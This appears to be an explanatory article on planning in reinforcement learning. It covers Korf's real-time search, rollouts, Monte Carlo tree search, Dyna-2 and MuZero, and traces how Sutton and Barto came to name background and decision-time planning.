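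Finding predecessors is harder with a neural-network model, because a network that predicts the next state doesn't supply a list of the states that lead to a given one. *Organizing Experience* discusses a Dyna agent for continuous states and lists the ability to add predecessors to the queue among Dyna's advantages over experience replay, in which an agent can only relearn from real transitions it has stored. A research post from Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, describes another approach, in which the agent starts from a hypothetical state and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises its priority fastest.

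Some recent systems use priorities to choose which real data the world model learns from, rather than which simulated states the agent updates. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents*, built an agent that learns its policy entirely from simulated experience and used prioritized replay to train its world model. They called this technique underexplored in such agents. *Prioritized Model Experience Replay* (2026) trains the model of a Dyna-style agent on a mixture of randomly chosen real transitions and ones that the model predicted badly.

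### Working backwards from the news

Prioritized sweeping is background planning because its priorities depend on how much values have changed, not on the agent's next decision. Moore and Atkeson's queue begins with the state the agent has just left, but the agent has already acted there, and the updates then spread backward to the states that lead to it. When nothing surprising has happened, the planner may be updating states in a distant part of the maze. As Brea points out, choosing an action takes no more computation than it does for a model-free agent.

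The updates can also reach states from many separate trips. In one of Brea's mazes, where the agent started each trip from a random position, prioritized sweeping soon learned to reach the goal from anywhere, even when Brea erased its model after every trip. Brea compared it with episodic control, which stores the best return the agent has achieved from each state and action. Episodic control began well but soon fell behind even Q-learning with an exploration bonus, because it couldn't join part of one route to part of another.

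Brea calls this "background planning" and contrasts it with a forward search before every decision. Moore and Atkeson used neither term. Their conference paper describes a "memory-based" technique and contains the word "planning" only in the title of a paper by Sutton. They considered the technique most closely related to the way A*, a classical algorithm for finding shortest paths, schedules its search. Peng and Williams did speak of planning. They took their vocabulary from Dyna, and their 1992 report is titled *Efficient Search Control in Dyna*. In 2013 van Seijen and Sutton described prioritized sweeping as planning, without the word "background".

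Ordering updates by the size of the change has a drawback in large problems, because it puts a big change in a part of the maze that the agent will never visit again ahead of a small change that would affect its next move.

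## Searching ahead from the current state

A planner that searches forward from the agent's current state doesn't have this drawback, because it spends all its computation on the next move. This approach developed largely outside reinforcement learning, in research on game-playing programs. Claude Shannon described the basic method in a 1950 paper on computer chess. Before each move, the program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula. It then chooses the move with the best score, assuming that the opponent will make the replies that are worst for the program. After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position.

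### Korf's real-time search

In the 1980s, programs for problems without an opponent, such as finding a route or solving a sliding-tile puzzle, instead computed a complete solution before making the first move. The standard algorithm, A*, ranks partial routes by f = g + h, where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost.

Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, objected that such algorithms can't be used in real time because they can't commit to a move until they have found the whole solution. He proposed searching as a chess program does. The agent looks ahead a fixed number of moves, computes f for every state at the edge of the search, and makes one move towards the state with the lowest f. Then it searches again, because the new search may favour a different second move.

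A year later, Korf's second paper, *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, showed that a simple shortcut could extend this search. The agent remembers the lowest f found so far and abandons any path whose f equals or exceeds it. In a puzzle with 99 tiles, an agent searching 100,000 positions per move could then look 50 moves ahead instead of 10.

An agent that commits to moves on limited information can walk in circles. Korf's algorithm RTA* (real-time A*) prevents this by keeping a table of visited states. When the agent leaves a state, the algorithm stores the f of the second-best move, which estimates the distance to the goal if the agent comes back and takes that move instead. Each trip round a loop raises the stored values on it, until some way out looks shorter.

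Suppose an agent is in state X, which has two neighbours, P and Q, each one move away. The agent estimates that P is 2 moves from the goal and Q is 3. The route from X through P therefore looks 3 moves long and the route through Q looks 4, so the agent stores 4 for X and goes to P. If P is a dead end, the agent returns to X and tries Q. But if the route through P does reach the goal in 3 moves, the stored 4 is too high, and the agent will overestimate the distance from X on later trips.

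For repeated trips, Korf therefore introduced LRTA* (learning real-time A*), which stores the best figure instead. It stores 3 at X. When the agent finds that P leads only back to X, LRTA* raises the value of P from 2 to 4. From X, the route through P now looks 5 moves long, so the agent goes to Q. On its next trip, it goes from X straight to Q. Korf proved that over repeated trips the stored values become exact along every best route if the initial estimates never exceed the true distances and the agent breaks ties at random.

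He tested RTA* on 1,000 random starting positions for each of three puzzles:

| Puzzle | Moves searched ahead | Positions examined per move | Average solution | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 moves | 21 moves |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 moves | 53 moves |
| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 moves | about 100 moves (an estimate) |

The program found solutions in tens of seconds or less, but they were two to four times longer than necessary. According to Korf, they included the first solutions to the 24-tile puzzle by heuristic search. He collected the work in a journal article in 1990.

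LRTA* does decision-time planning, since it searches from the current state before every move. It is also an early example of a method that keeps part of each search. It stores one number for each visited state, which affects later choices, and discards the rest.

### Updating the states the agent visits

In 1995 Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh extended LRTA* to environments with chance outcomes, and called the result real-time dynamic programming. When the agent enters a state, it recomputes that state's value from its model, using the same kind of expected update as Moore and Atkeson's agent, and takes the action with the best computed value. Ordinary dynamic programming updates every state in turn, whereas this agent may never compute anything for states it doesn't enter. In a class of problems where the agent has to reach a goal, the values still become correct for every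 state the best policy visits, as long as the initial values are optimistic, since the agent might never visit a state whose value is too low.

In the earlier example, the reward for one action in B falls from 10 to 1 and the agent's model records the change. A real-time dynamic programming agent at A still looks up the old value of 10 for B, so it goes left. In B it recomputes the value, finds that the best action now gives a reward of 4, and takes it. On the second run it computes 3.6 for left and 4.5 for right, and goes right. An agent that searched to the end of the episode would have gone right on the first run, and an agent with no model would not have gone right until the third.

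The method falls between the two kinds of planning. When the agent chooses an action, it uses its model to look one step ahead from its current state, which is decision-time planning. But it stores the result, and its choices depend on values it stored during earlier visits to other states. The agent can also run the same procedure on simulated trips before it starts acting, which is background planning with the simulated trips serving as search control.

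### Rollouts in backgammon

Searching every possibility to a fixed depth works badly in backgammon, where a player has about 20 legal moves on a typical turn and the dice can fall in 21 different ways. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994), Gregory Galperin of MIT sampled the possibilities instead. He started with a program that had learned a value function by playing against itself. During a match, the program simulated many games to the end for each legal move, using the value function to choose moves for both sides, and then made the move that had won most often. Galperin called each simulated game a rollout. The program with rollouts beat the one without them 75% of the time.

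Galperin then worked with Gerald Tesauro of IBM, whose program TD-Gammon was one of the strongest backgammon players of the time. Their 1996 conference paper, *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, described the method for any policy and any environment that can be simulated. The agent estimates the value of each action by taking it in simulation, following a fixed base policy from then on, and averaging the results of many trials. It then takes the action with the best average. This amounts to one round of policy iteration for a single state.

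With B actions per turn and a depth of D turns, the time for a full search grows as Bᴰ. Rollouts with N trials per action take time proportional to N × B × D, so the program can play to the end of the game. But competing backgammon moves often differ by about 0.01 points in expected score, and telling them apart takes 10,000 or more trials per move. Even after dropping hopeless moves early, the program had to simulate about a million decisions for each real one. Tesauro and Galperin used supercomputers with 16 to 32 processors to bring the time down to seconds.

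They played three simple neural networks against TD-Gammon in its basic setting, with and without rollouts. The scores are average points per game, and a positive score means that the network beat TD-Gammon:

| Base policy | Alone | With rollouts | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-1 (sees only the board) | −0.52 | −0.01 | 5 seconds |
| Lin-2 (Lin-1 with random noise added) | −0.65 | −0.02 | 5 seconds |
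| Lin-3 (has a few hand-made features) | −0.32 | +0.04 | 10 seconds |

Networks of beginner to intermediate strength became about as good as TD-Gammon without any further training. Lin-3's lead of 0.04 is only about two standard errors, but it also did much better than basic TD-Gammon in a separate test on 800 positions.

Networks like TD-Gammon's were too slow to play simulated games to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each game after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. With 7-step games, the average error per move fell from 0.0120 points to 0.0018, and they estimated that the best human players would average 0.005 to 0.006. They advised treating this result with some suspicion, because the same network had also produced the data they used to grade the moves.

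A rollout measures how good an action is if the agent follows the base policy afterwards, which can hide the best action. In the three-state example with its original rewards, 4 and 10 in B and 5 in C, suppose the base policy always takes the 4 in B. However many rollouts the agent runs, it will get 3.6 for left and 4.5 for right, so it will go right. Left is worth 9 if the agent then takes the 10. Galperin recognised the general problem in 1994. He expected rollouts to help if the errors in the value function were random, but not if the function consistently failed to account for some strategy.

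### Growing a tree

Monte Carlo tree search deals with this problem by letting the simulated moves improve as the search goes on. The program keeps a tree of positions that begins at the current one, with an average result and a count of tries for each move in it. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree, preferring those with good results so far, until it reaches a position that still has untried moves.
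2. **Expansion.** It tries one of these moves and adds it to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the game with a simple, fast policy, which may be random.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the averages of all the moves in the tree that it made on the way.

The program then makes the real move with the best average, or the one it tried most often. After the opponent's reply it searches again, sometimes keeping the part of the old tree that is still reachable.

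In the three-state example, the search soon adds B to its tree. It then tries both actions there, finds the 10 and takes it in more and more of its simulations, so the average for left rises towards 9.

Always selecting the move with the best average would be risky, because a good move may have been unlucky in its first few tries. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which selects the move with the largest value of

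Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result of move a in position s, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it chose a there. The constant c scales the second term, a bonus for moves the search has seldom tried. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times and won 60% of those games, and tried another 20 times and won 50%. With c = 1, the first move scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the search tries the second. As the moves are tried more often, their bonuses shrink and the choice depends mainly on their average results.

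The formula resembles the exploration bonus in Dyna-Q+, but UCT tests its doubtful moves only in simulated games.

Tree search suited the game of Go because it needs no formula for scoring unfinished positions. Researchers had found such formulas hard to write for Go, where the effect of a move may not appear for tens or even hundreds of moves. By 2007, programs using UCT had reached master level on the small 9×9 board. (MuZero, a later program, runs a tree search with a model it has learned.)

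### Dyna-2 and its two memories

UCT starts each search without any learned information about Go and discards most of its results. A program that learns a value function from many games keeps what it learns but can't adapt to an unusual position. *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2008) combined the two approaches in an architecture named Dyna-2, after Sutton's earlier Dyna.

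A Dyna-2 agent has two sets of learned weights. The permanent memory changes only through real experience and gives the agent's general estimate of an action's value, Q(s, a). The transient memory changes only through simulated experience and supplies a correction for the current situation. The agent acts on the sum of the two:

Q̄(s, a) = Q(s, a) + correction(s, a)

At each real step, the agent does the following:

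1. It simulates complete episodes from its current state until its time runs out. It chooses the simulated actions mostly by Q̄, and after each one it adjusts the transient memory.
2. It chooses a real action, again mostly by Q̄.
3. It observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts the permanent memory.

The third step compares the reward with the permanent estimates Q, not with Q̄, so the results of the search affect the permanent memory only through the real actions the agent chooses. The agent clears the transient memory at the start of each real episode.

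A second memory helps because Go has far too many positions to store in a table. Silver and colleagues instead used nearly a million features, each of which detects a particular arrangement of stones in a particular square region of the board, no larger than 3×3. About 200 features match at any time, and their combined weights give the value of a move. With only one memory, each feature would need a single weight that served for every game. For example, Go players usually consider a shape called the empty triangle bad, and the permanent memory can learn this. The shape is good in some positions, and the transient memory can learn those exceptions from games simulated from those positions.

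The features also let the search generalise. When White threatens to cut a group of black stones in two, the program quickly learns that Black should connect them, and applies this wherever the same small pattern occurs in its simulations. UCT treats every position as new, so it has to work out the reply each time.

### The Go results

Silver and colleagues trained the permanent memory on 100,000 games of self-play and then tested their program, RLGO, on the 9×9 board against GnuGo, a standard benchmark opponent. They played 1,000 games for each setting. RLGO could simulate almost 2,000 games a second.

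With only the permanent memory, the program won 5% of its games. With only the transient memory and the same kind of features, it did slightly better than UCT, and with features no larger than 2×2 it still did about as well as UCT. It did best with both memories, outperforming UCT by a significant margin.

The permanent memory alone picks a move immediately, while the other versions first simulate up to thousands of games, so the gap between 5% and UCT's level is not between programs using the same amount of computation. Still, the result shows that simple features, too crude to describe Go in general, can be good enough when the program fits them to one position at a time. The permanent memory helped further by giving the simulations a better starting point.

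RLGO's strongest version also used Q̄ to score positions in a conventional chess-style search several moves deep. It reached a rating of 2130 on the Computer Go Server, higher than any handcrafted or traditional search program. The same search did much worse with only the permanent memory. But programs that extended UCT were still stronger. One of them, MoGo, also combined learned knowledge with search, by treating the learned value of a move as if it came from a certain number of simulated games. If that number were 50, a learned value of 0.4 and an average of 0.6 over 50 actual simulated games would combine to give 0.5.

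Silver and colleagues presented MoGo's search as a special case of Dyna-2. Dyna-2 reduces to ordinary learning without its transient memory and to pure search without its permanent memory. With the right settings, that search is Monte Carlo tree search.

Dyna-2 starts all its simulations from the current state, whereas the original Dyna could simulate updates for any part of the maze. The Go experiments therefore combined decision-time planning with learning, and they don't test how well decision-time planning combines with background planning. One could argue that the 100,000 self-play games were background planning, since a program that knows the rules of Go can produce such games without an opponent. Silver and colleagues counted them as real experience, but in a game with known rules, the label depends on what one treats as the environment.

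The same three researchers, Silver, Sutton and Müller, developed the search half further in *Temporal-Difference Search in Computer Go*, which gave the name TD search to temporal-difference learning combined with simulation from the current position.

### Online, real-time, lookahead, search

None of these researchers called their methods decision-time planning. They chose names that set the methods apart from whatever was usual in their own field:

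| Work | Name | The usual alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Korf, 1987 | Real-time search, lookahead | Finding the whole solution before the first move |
| Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995 | Real-time dynamic programming | Updating every state |
| Tesauro and Galperin, 1996 | On-line policy improvement, Monte Carlo search | Off-line training, or sweeps through all the states |
| Silver and colleagues, 2008 | Sample-based search | Sample-based planning in general, including Dyna |

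The older terms "online" and "offline" come closest to the modern distinction, but people used them in two ways. In robotics and classical AI, offline planning happens before the agent starts to act, and online planning alternates with acting. For Tesauro and Galperin, on-line improvement also meant computing a better action for the current state in real time. Dyna's simulated updates are online only in the first sense, because the agent makes them during its task but not for its current state. Silver and colleagues used the words in roughly the first sense when they described the permanent memory as learned offline and the transient memory as learned online.

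Korf wrote before Dyna existed, and Tesauro and Galperin did not mention it. By 2001, some AI researchers used the term "agent-centered search" for planning restricted to the states around the agent, and they described Dyna and prioritized sweeping as related methods without that restriction. In 2008, Silver and colleagues drew the contrast within reinforcement learning, using "sample-based planning" for any learning from simulated experience, such as Dyna, and "sample-based search" for simulating from the current state to find the best action there. Sutton and Barto's textbook later grouped heuristic search, rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search together as decision-time planning.

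## How the textbook named the two kinds of planning

Sutton and Barto arrived at that grouping and its two names slowly. The planning chapter in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1998, covers Dyna, prioritized sweeping and heuristic search (the general name for methods like Korf's), but it doesn't use the terms "background planning" or "decision-time planning". Both terms appear in the second edition, published in 2018, and drafts from the years between show how the wording changed.

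### The 1998 edition

The 1998 chapter divides planning into state-space and plan-space planning, not background and decision-time planning. In state-space planning, the agent searches through states for a good policy or a path to a goal, while in plan-space planning it searches through whole plans, changing one into another. Sutton and Barto do not pursue plan-space planning because it is hard to apply efficiently when outcomes are uncertain. Dyna, prioritized sweeping and heuristic search are all state-space planning methods.

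They argued that the methods in that group all compute values by applying backups (their word for updates at the time) to simulated experience, and differ only in the kind of backup, the order of the backups and how long the agent keeps the results. They also thought people had exaggerated the contrast between deliberative planning and reactive decision-making. Given these views, they had little reason to split state-space planning into two kinds.

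Still, most of the later distinction is already there in pieces. They wrote that the Dyna-Q agent responds instantly to what it observes while "always planning in the background". They described heuristic search, by contrast, as "planning as part of a policy computation". The agent searches ahead, takes the best action and discards the values it computed, leaving its stored value function unchanged.

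The next chapter of the 1998 book lists dimensions along which reinforcement learning methods vary, and two of them bear on planning. Timing is whether the agent makes its backups while selecting an action or only afterwards, and memory is whether it keeps the resulting values permanently or only until it has selected the action. Heuristic search makes backups during selection and then discards the values, while Dyna makes backups afterwards and keeps the values. Because the two dimensions are separate, they can also describe an algorithm like Korf's LRTA*, which searches before each move and stores one of the results.

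Barto's (1999) lecture slides, *Chapter 9*, cover the same material in the same order, from models and Dyna to heuristic search, but none of them is about planning at decision time.

### A deep search made of small updates

Sutton had already argued that Dyna's one-step updates add up to a deep search. In 1998 Sutton and Barto applied the same argument to heuristic search, which an agent can carry out as one-step backups if it starts at the bottom of the tree. Take the three-state example after the reward in B has dropped from 10 to 1. An agent at A that searches to the end of the episode makes five backups:

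| Backup | New value |
|---|---|
| The unchanged action in B | 4 |
| The altered action in B | 1 |
| The only action in C | 5 |
| Left at A | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Right at A | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

A Dyna agent with a step size of 1 that processed these five pairs in this order would write the same five numbers into its table. Sutton and Barto concluded that deep searches succeed because they concentrate computation on states and actions that could come next, not because they use multistep backups as such. Similarly, a person playing checkers does better to think about checkers, even if they spend more of their life on chess.

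The three-state example is too small to show this benefit because the tree from A contains every pair. In chess, a search from the current position can skip nearly all possible positions.

On this view, heuristic search was one way to choose which backups an agent should make. Sutton and Barto suggested that its use for selecting actions "may not be its most important aspect". They thought other planning methods might also search more deeply along the more promising lines, and knew of no one who had tried this.

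### Drafts of the second edition

Sutton and Barto changed little in a draft with the copyright dates 2014 and 2015. They kept the passage on heuristic search nearly word for word, including "planning as part of a policy computation", and added a heading for Monte Carlo tree search with no text under it.

The draft dated 2014 to 2016 is the first of these versions to set out the distinction in full. Before heuristic search and a finished section on Monte Carlo tree search, Sutton and Barto added a section called "Planning as Part of Action Selection", which describes two ways of thinking about planning. In one, planning gradually improves a policy or value function that is good in all states generally. In the other, the agent begins and completes its planning after encountering each new state, and the output is "a single decision".

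They still had no convenient names for the two kinds of planning. They called the second kind "planning within action selection" and described heuristic search as a family of "planning-as-part-of-action-selection methods". They did not name the first kind, although they advised "doing planning in the background" when an agent has to respond quickly.

They also cut the paragraph suggesting that heuristic search might matter most as a guide to distributing backups. They gave no reason for the new emphasis, but Monte Carlo tree search is a likely one. They credited it with much of the improvement in Go programs from weak amateur level in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. It typically keeps no value function from one move to the next, so it fits badly into a chapter about gradually improving stored values.

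The same draft kept the older way of thinking alongside the new one. It described prioritized sweeping as "backward focusing", because the method works back from states whose values have changed. It called the opposite strategy, which favours states the agent can easily reach, "forward focusing". It presented planning for the current state as the extreme form of forward focusing, while also treating it as a separate way of thinking about planning.

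The section had its final title, "Planning at Decision Time", by January 1, 2018, the date on a draft that Sutton and Barto described as complete. The published book keeps that section title and uses the modern terms "background planning" and "decision-time planning".

| Version | Section title | Term for heuristic search | Wording for Dyna's kind of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 edition | Heuristic Search | "planning as part of a policy computation" | "planning in the background" |
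| Draft, 2014–2015 | Heuristic Search | "planning as part of a policy computation" | "planning in the background" |
| Draft, 2014–2016 | Planning as Part of Action Selection | "planning-as-part-of-action-selection" | "planning in the background" |
| 2018 edition | Planning at Decision Time | "decision-time planning" | "background planning" |

### The 2018 definitions

In the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto wrote that an agent can use planning "in at least two ways", which they called background planning and decision-time planning. Their definitions closely follow those in the 2014–2016 draft.

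The word "background" covers more here than it did in 1998. Back then it described Dyna-Q, which plans alongside its acting. In 2018 the typical examples are Dyna and dynamic programming, and dynamic programming can finish before the agent takes its first step. The definition therefore depends on whether the planning focuses on the current state, and the schedule is secondary. (Some later writers narrow the term again, to planning during training.)

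The simplest decision-time planning differs little from choosing actions by their stored values. Sutton and Barto's simplest case, which they call "almost degenerate", is an agent that stores values for states and not for actions. In the three-state example with its original rewards, an agent with action values reads off 9 for left and 4.5 for right. An agent with state values has 10 for B and 5 for C. It needs the model to find that left leads to B and right leads to C, and then it computes the same 9 and 4.5. Both agents go left, but only the second has planned at decision time. The tic-tac-toe player from the start of their textbook also belongs to this class, since it compares the positions that its possible moves would produce. It has no model of its opponent, but it knows what the board will look like after its own move.

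Sutton and Barto also explained why a decision-time planner usually discards its results. The values it computes are specific to the current state and the actions available there. Many applications have so many states that the agent is unlikely to return to the same one for a long time, so it loses little by discarding the values. This explanation is convincing for backgammon, which has 10²⁰ states, but much less so for Sutton's 6-by-9 maze, where the agent starts every trip from the same square and would repeat the same search each time.

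Deeper searches usually produce better actions if the model is perfect, but they take longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 in a stored value can change the estimate at the root by up to 8.1 if the search looks two moves ahead, but by at most about 0.05 if it looks 50 moves ahead, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. This is one reason to reserve decision-time planning for agents that don't need to respond quickly.

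### Planning that focuses without searching

Sutton and Barto treated the two kinds of planning as separate mainly for teaching. They wrote that the two can blend in natural ways, but that studying them separately first is a good way to understand them. Some of the methods they cover just before the definitions come close to blending the two.

One method is trajectory sampling, in which the agent simulates whole sequences of states by following its current policy and updates those states, instead of choosing states at random. A chess player does something similar by studying positions that could arise in real games rather than random arrangements of pieces.

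Sutton and Barto compared trajectory sampling with updating every state-action pair in turn. They generated 200 random tasks with 1,000 states each. Every state had two actions, each action led to one of b equally likely next states, and each step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the episode. Whether b was 1, 3 or 10, trajectory sampling improved the policy faster at first but more slowly in the long run, probably because the common states soon had correct values and updating them again was useless. In tasks with 10,000 states and b = 1, the early advantage was large and long-lasting. Sutton and Barto cautioned that the results came only from tasks generated this way, but thought they suggested a great advantage for trajectory sampling in large problems where the policy visits few of the states.

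Trajectory sampling is background planning because its simulated trajectories begin at the start of the task, regardless of the agent's current state. If they began at that state and the agent used the results to choose its next action, the same procedure would be decision-time planning. Dyna-2's search does roughly this.

Real-time dynamic programming is even closer to the boundary between the two kinds of planning. Sutton and Barto tested it on a simulated racetrack, where a car has to get round a bend in as few steps as possible without leaving the track. The car can reach 9,115 states, but only 599 lie on a best route from the starting line. Ordinary dynamic programming needed 252,784 updates to converge. Real-time dynamic programming updated only the state the car was in and needed 127,600 updates. In an average run, it never updated about 290 of the states. Both methods produced policies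 that crossed the finish line in 14 to 15 steps on average.

They added that the method can also update the states it visits during a deeper search from the current state, which makes it very similar to the mixture of the two kinds they recommend.

### Offline, online, training and play

Other textbooks divide the same methods differently. In *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray use "offline" for methods that compute a policy before the agent acts in the real problem. They use "online planning" for methods that reason about the states reachable from the current one, such as forward search and Monte Carlo tree search. Their online planning is much the same as decision-time planning. But "offline" doesn't exactly match "background", because Dyna's planning, which runs during the task, fits neither category.

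In *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022), Dimitri Bertsekas, a specialist in dynamic programming, uses the terms "off-line training" and "on-line play" for two parts of one system. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, trains its neural networks before a match and uses them to search ahead during the match. TD-Gammon has the same two parts. Bertsekas is mainly interested in why the player with search is so much stronger than the trained network alone.

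He answers that looking ahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, a classical technique for solving equations, applied to the Bellman equation. Newton's method improves a reasonable starting guess very quickly, so the final play can be much better than the trained values it starts from. In the three-state example with its original rewards, suppose that training has left B with a value of 7 instead of 10. An agent at A that looks one step ahead computes 6.3 for left and 4.5 for right, and goes left. In B it looks ahead again and takes the reward of 10, so it loses no reward from the error of 3 in its value for B.

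Bertsekas's terms describe stages in the life of a system, while Sutton and Barto's describe uses of a model. A program that searches before every move of its training games is therefore planning at decision time in Sutton and Barto's terms, even though the search happens during what Bertsekas calls off-line training.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and colleagues, replaces the single division with several questions. One is whether planning starts at random states, states the agent has visited, high-priority states or the current state. Another is whether the agent uses the result to choose its next action, to train its stored policy or values, or both. Dyna-Q starts from visited states and prioritized sweeping from high-priority states, and both use the results for training. Plain Monte Carlo tree search starts from the current state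 and uses the result to act. An agent that searches from the current state and then trains on the result fits this scheme without a special category, but in Sutton and Barto's two terms it has to be called a mixture. The scheme follows, at least in spirit, the separate dimensions of 1998.

### A credit to the wrong edition

Sutton and Barto's two terms have spread. Kevin Murphy, known for his machine learning textbooks, uses both in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024). *Bellman* (2021), by John McLeod, Hrvoje Stojic and colleagues, presents a software toolbox for building and comparing agents that learn a model, and uses the two terms to classify these agents.

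The Bellman paper credits the terms to the 1998 edition. This is fair as a credit for the ideas, because Sutton and Barto described both kinds of planning there, including Dyna-Q "planning in the background". But the 1998 planning chapter contains neither term, and the draft dated 2014 to 2016 still used "planning as part of action selection". The right citation for the two names is the 2018 edition.

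## MuZero, where search picks the move and trains the network

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, Go, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 video games without knowing their rules in advance. It runs a tree search before every move and trains its neural network on the results, so each search affects both the next move and the program's play in later games.

MuZero takes most of its search and training from its predecessor, AlphaZero, which is given the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's single neural network, which has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It uses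 the rules to simulate moves, and the network to choose which moves to examine and to score new positions, so it doesn't have to simulate games to the end. AlphaZero trains on games against itself, adjusting the value output towards the result of each game and the policy output towards the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero never lost, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

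### A model in three parts

AlphaZero needs the rules to compute the position after each simulated move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a learned model. MuZero's network consists of three functions:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. In Atari video games, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that went with them.
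- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

In symbols, with o for observations and k for the number of imagined steps:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To look two moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g twice.

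The hidden states don't have to resemble the board or the screen, because the network isn't trained to reconstruct either one. They only have to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, policies and values. A model of a video game can therefore leave out a cloud drifting across the background if the cloud never affects the score.

Schrittwieser and colleagues called such a model value equivalent, meaning that the total reward along a path through the model matches the total along the same path in the real environment. The idea came from the predictron, a 2017 system that predicted values without choosing actions. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes MuZero as "joining the Predictron with self-play".

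MuZero has a list of legal moves only for the current position. It has no such list deeper in the tree, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games. The search can also run past the end of a game, and the network learns to keep predicting the same value there.

### One search for every move

MuZero's search begins at the hidden state for the current position and runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The simulations work as in other Monte Carlo tree searches, except that MuZero doesn't play the game out. When it reaches an action it hasn't yet tried, it calls g once to get the reward and the new hidden state, and f once to get the policy and value there. It then uses the rewards on the path and this new value to update the average value of each action on the path.

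On the way down the tree, MuZero always takes the action with the highest score, which is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q and N mean the same as in UCT, except that MuZero rescales Q to run from 0 to 1. P(s, a), called the policy prior, is the probability that the policy output gives to the action. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of tries.

UCT gives the same bonus to any two moves that the search has tried equally often, whereas MuZero gives a larger bonus to the move to which its network gives a higher probability. Suppose a search has tried one move 80 times with an average of 0.60 and another 20 times with an average of 0.50. If the network gives both moves a probability of 0.5, they score 0.68 and 0.80, so the search tries the second move next. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they score 0.74 and 0.56, so the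 search tries the first move again.

After the simulations, MuZero picks a real action at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one. If 50 simulations split 30, 15 and 5 among three actions, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. In the last quarter of its Atari training, MuZero first raises the counts to the fourth power, so the most-tried action's probability becomes 94%.

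Up to this point, MuZero is a decision-time planner in Sutton and Barto's sense.

### What the network learns from a search

MuZero stores each position it reaches, along with the action, the reward and the search's results. To train, it picks a stored position, computes the hidden state, and runs the model five steps forward using the actions it really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

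| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent received |
| Policy | The share of simulations that the search gave to each action in that position |
| Value | In board games, the final result. In Atari, the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's value estimate for the position after them |

The loss, which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights θ, adds up the three kinds of error:

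l = Σₖ [ lʳ(u, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u, z and π are the targets for reward, value and policy at step k. The last term, scaled by the constant c, penalizes large weights.

Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, and the search spends 40 of its 50 simulations on the first. Training then moves the network's prediction towards 0.8 and 0.2. The next search from a similar position starts with better guidance and may produce a better training target.

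The network uses the same weights for every position, so this adjustment also changes its play in positions that the search never examined. Background planning also produces lasting improvement across many states, but here the planning focused on the current state. MuZero follows Sutton and Barto's suggestion of planning for the current state and keeping the results, but it keeps them in a neural network instead of a table. Unlike Dyna, which updates its values from simulated steps as if they were real, MuZero trains on sequences the agent actually played, and the search supplies only some of the targets.

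In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues scored play on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous agent, which has no model. MuZero still failed at some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it scored 0 points and the human scored 4,753.

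Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied how long the trained program could search. In Go, it kept improving up to 10 seconds a move, about 100 times as long as it had in training, and its learned model worked as well as the real rules did for AlphaZero. In Atari, more search raised scores only slightly, and they levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played Atari well even without search, using only its policy output. The researchers suggested that by the end of training the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

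Search mattered more during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero trained with Q-learning and without search learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. Training with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 actions, still produced an effective policy, but more simulations led to much higher scores.

### Reanalyze: searching where no move is pending

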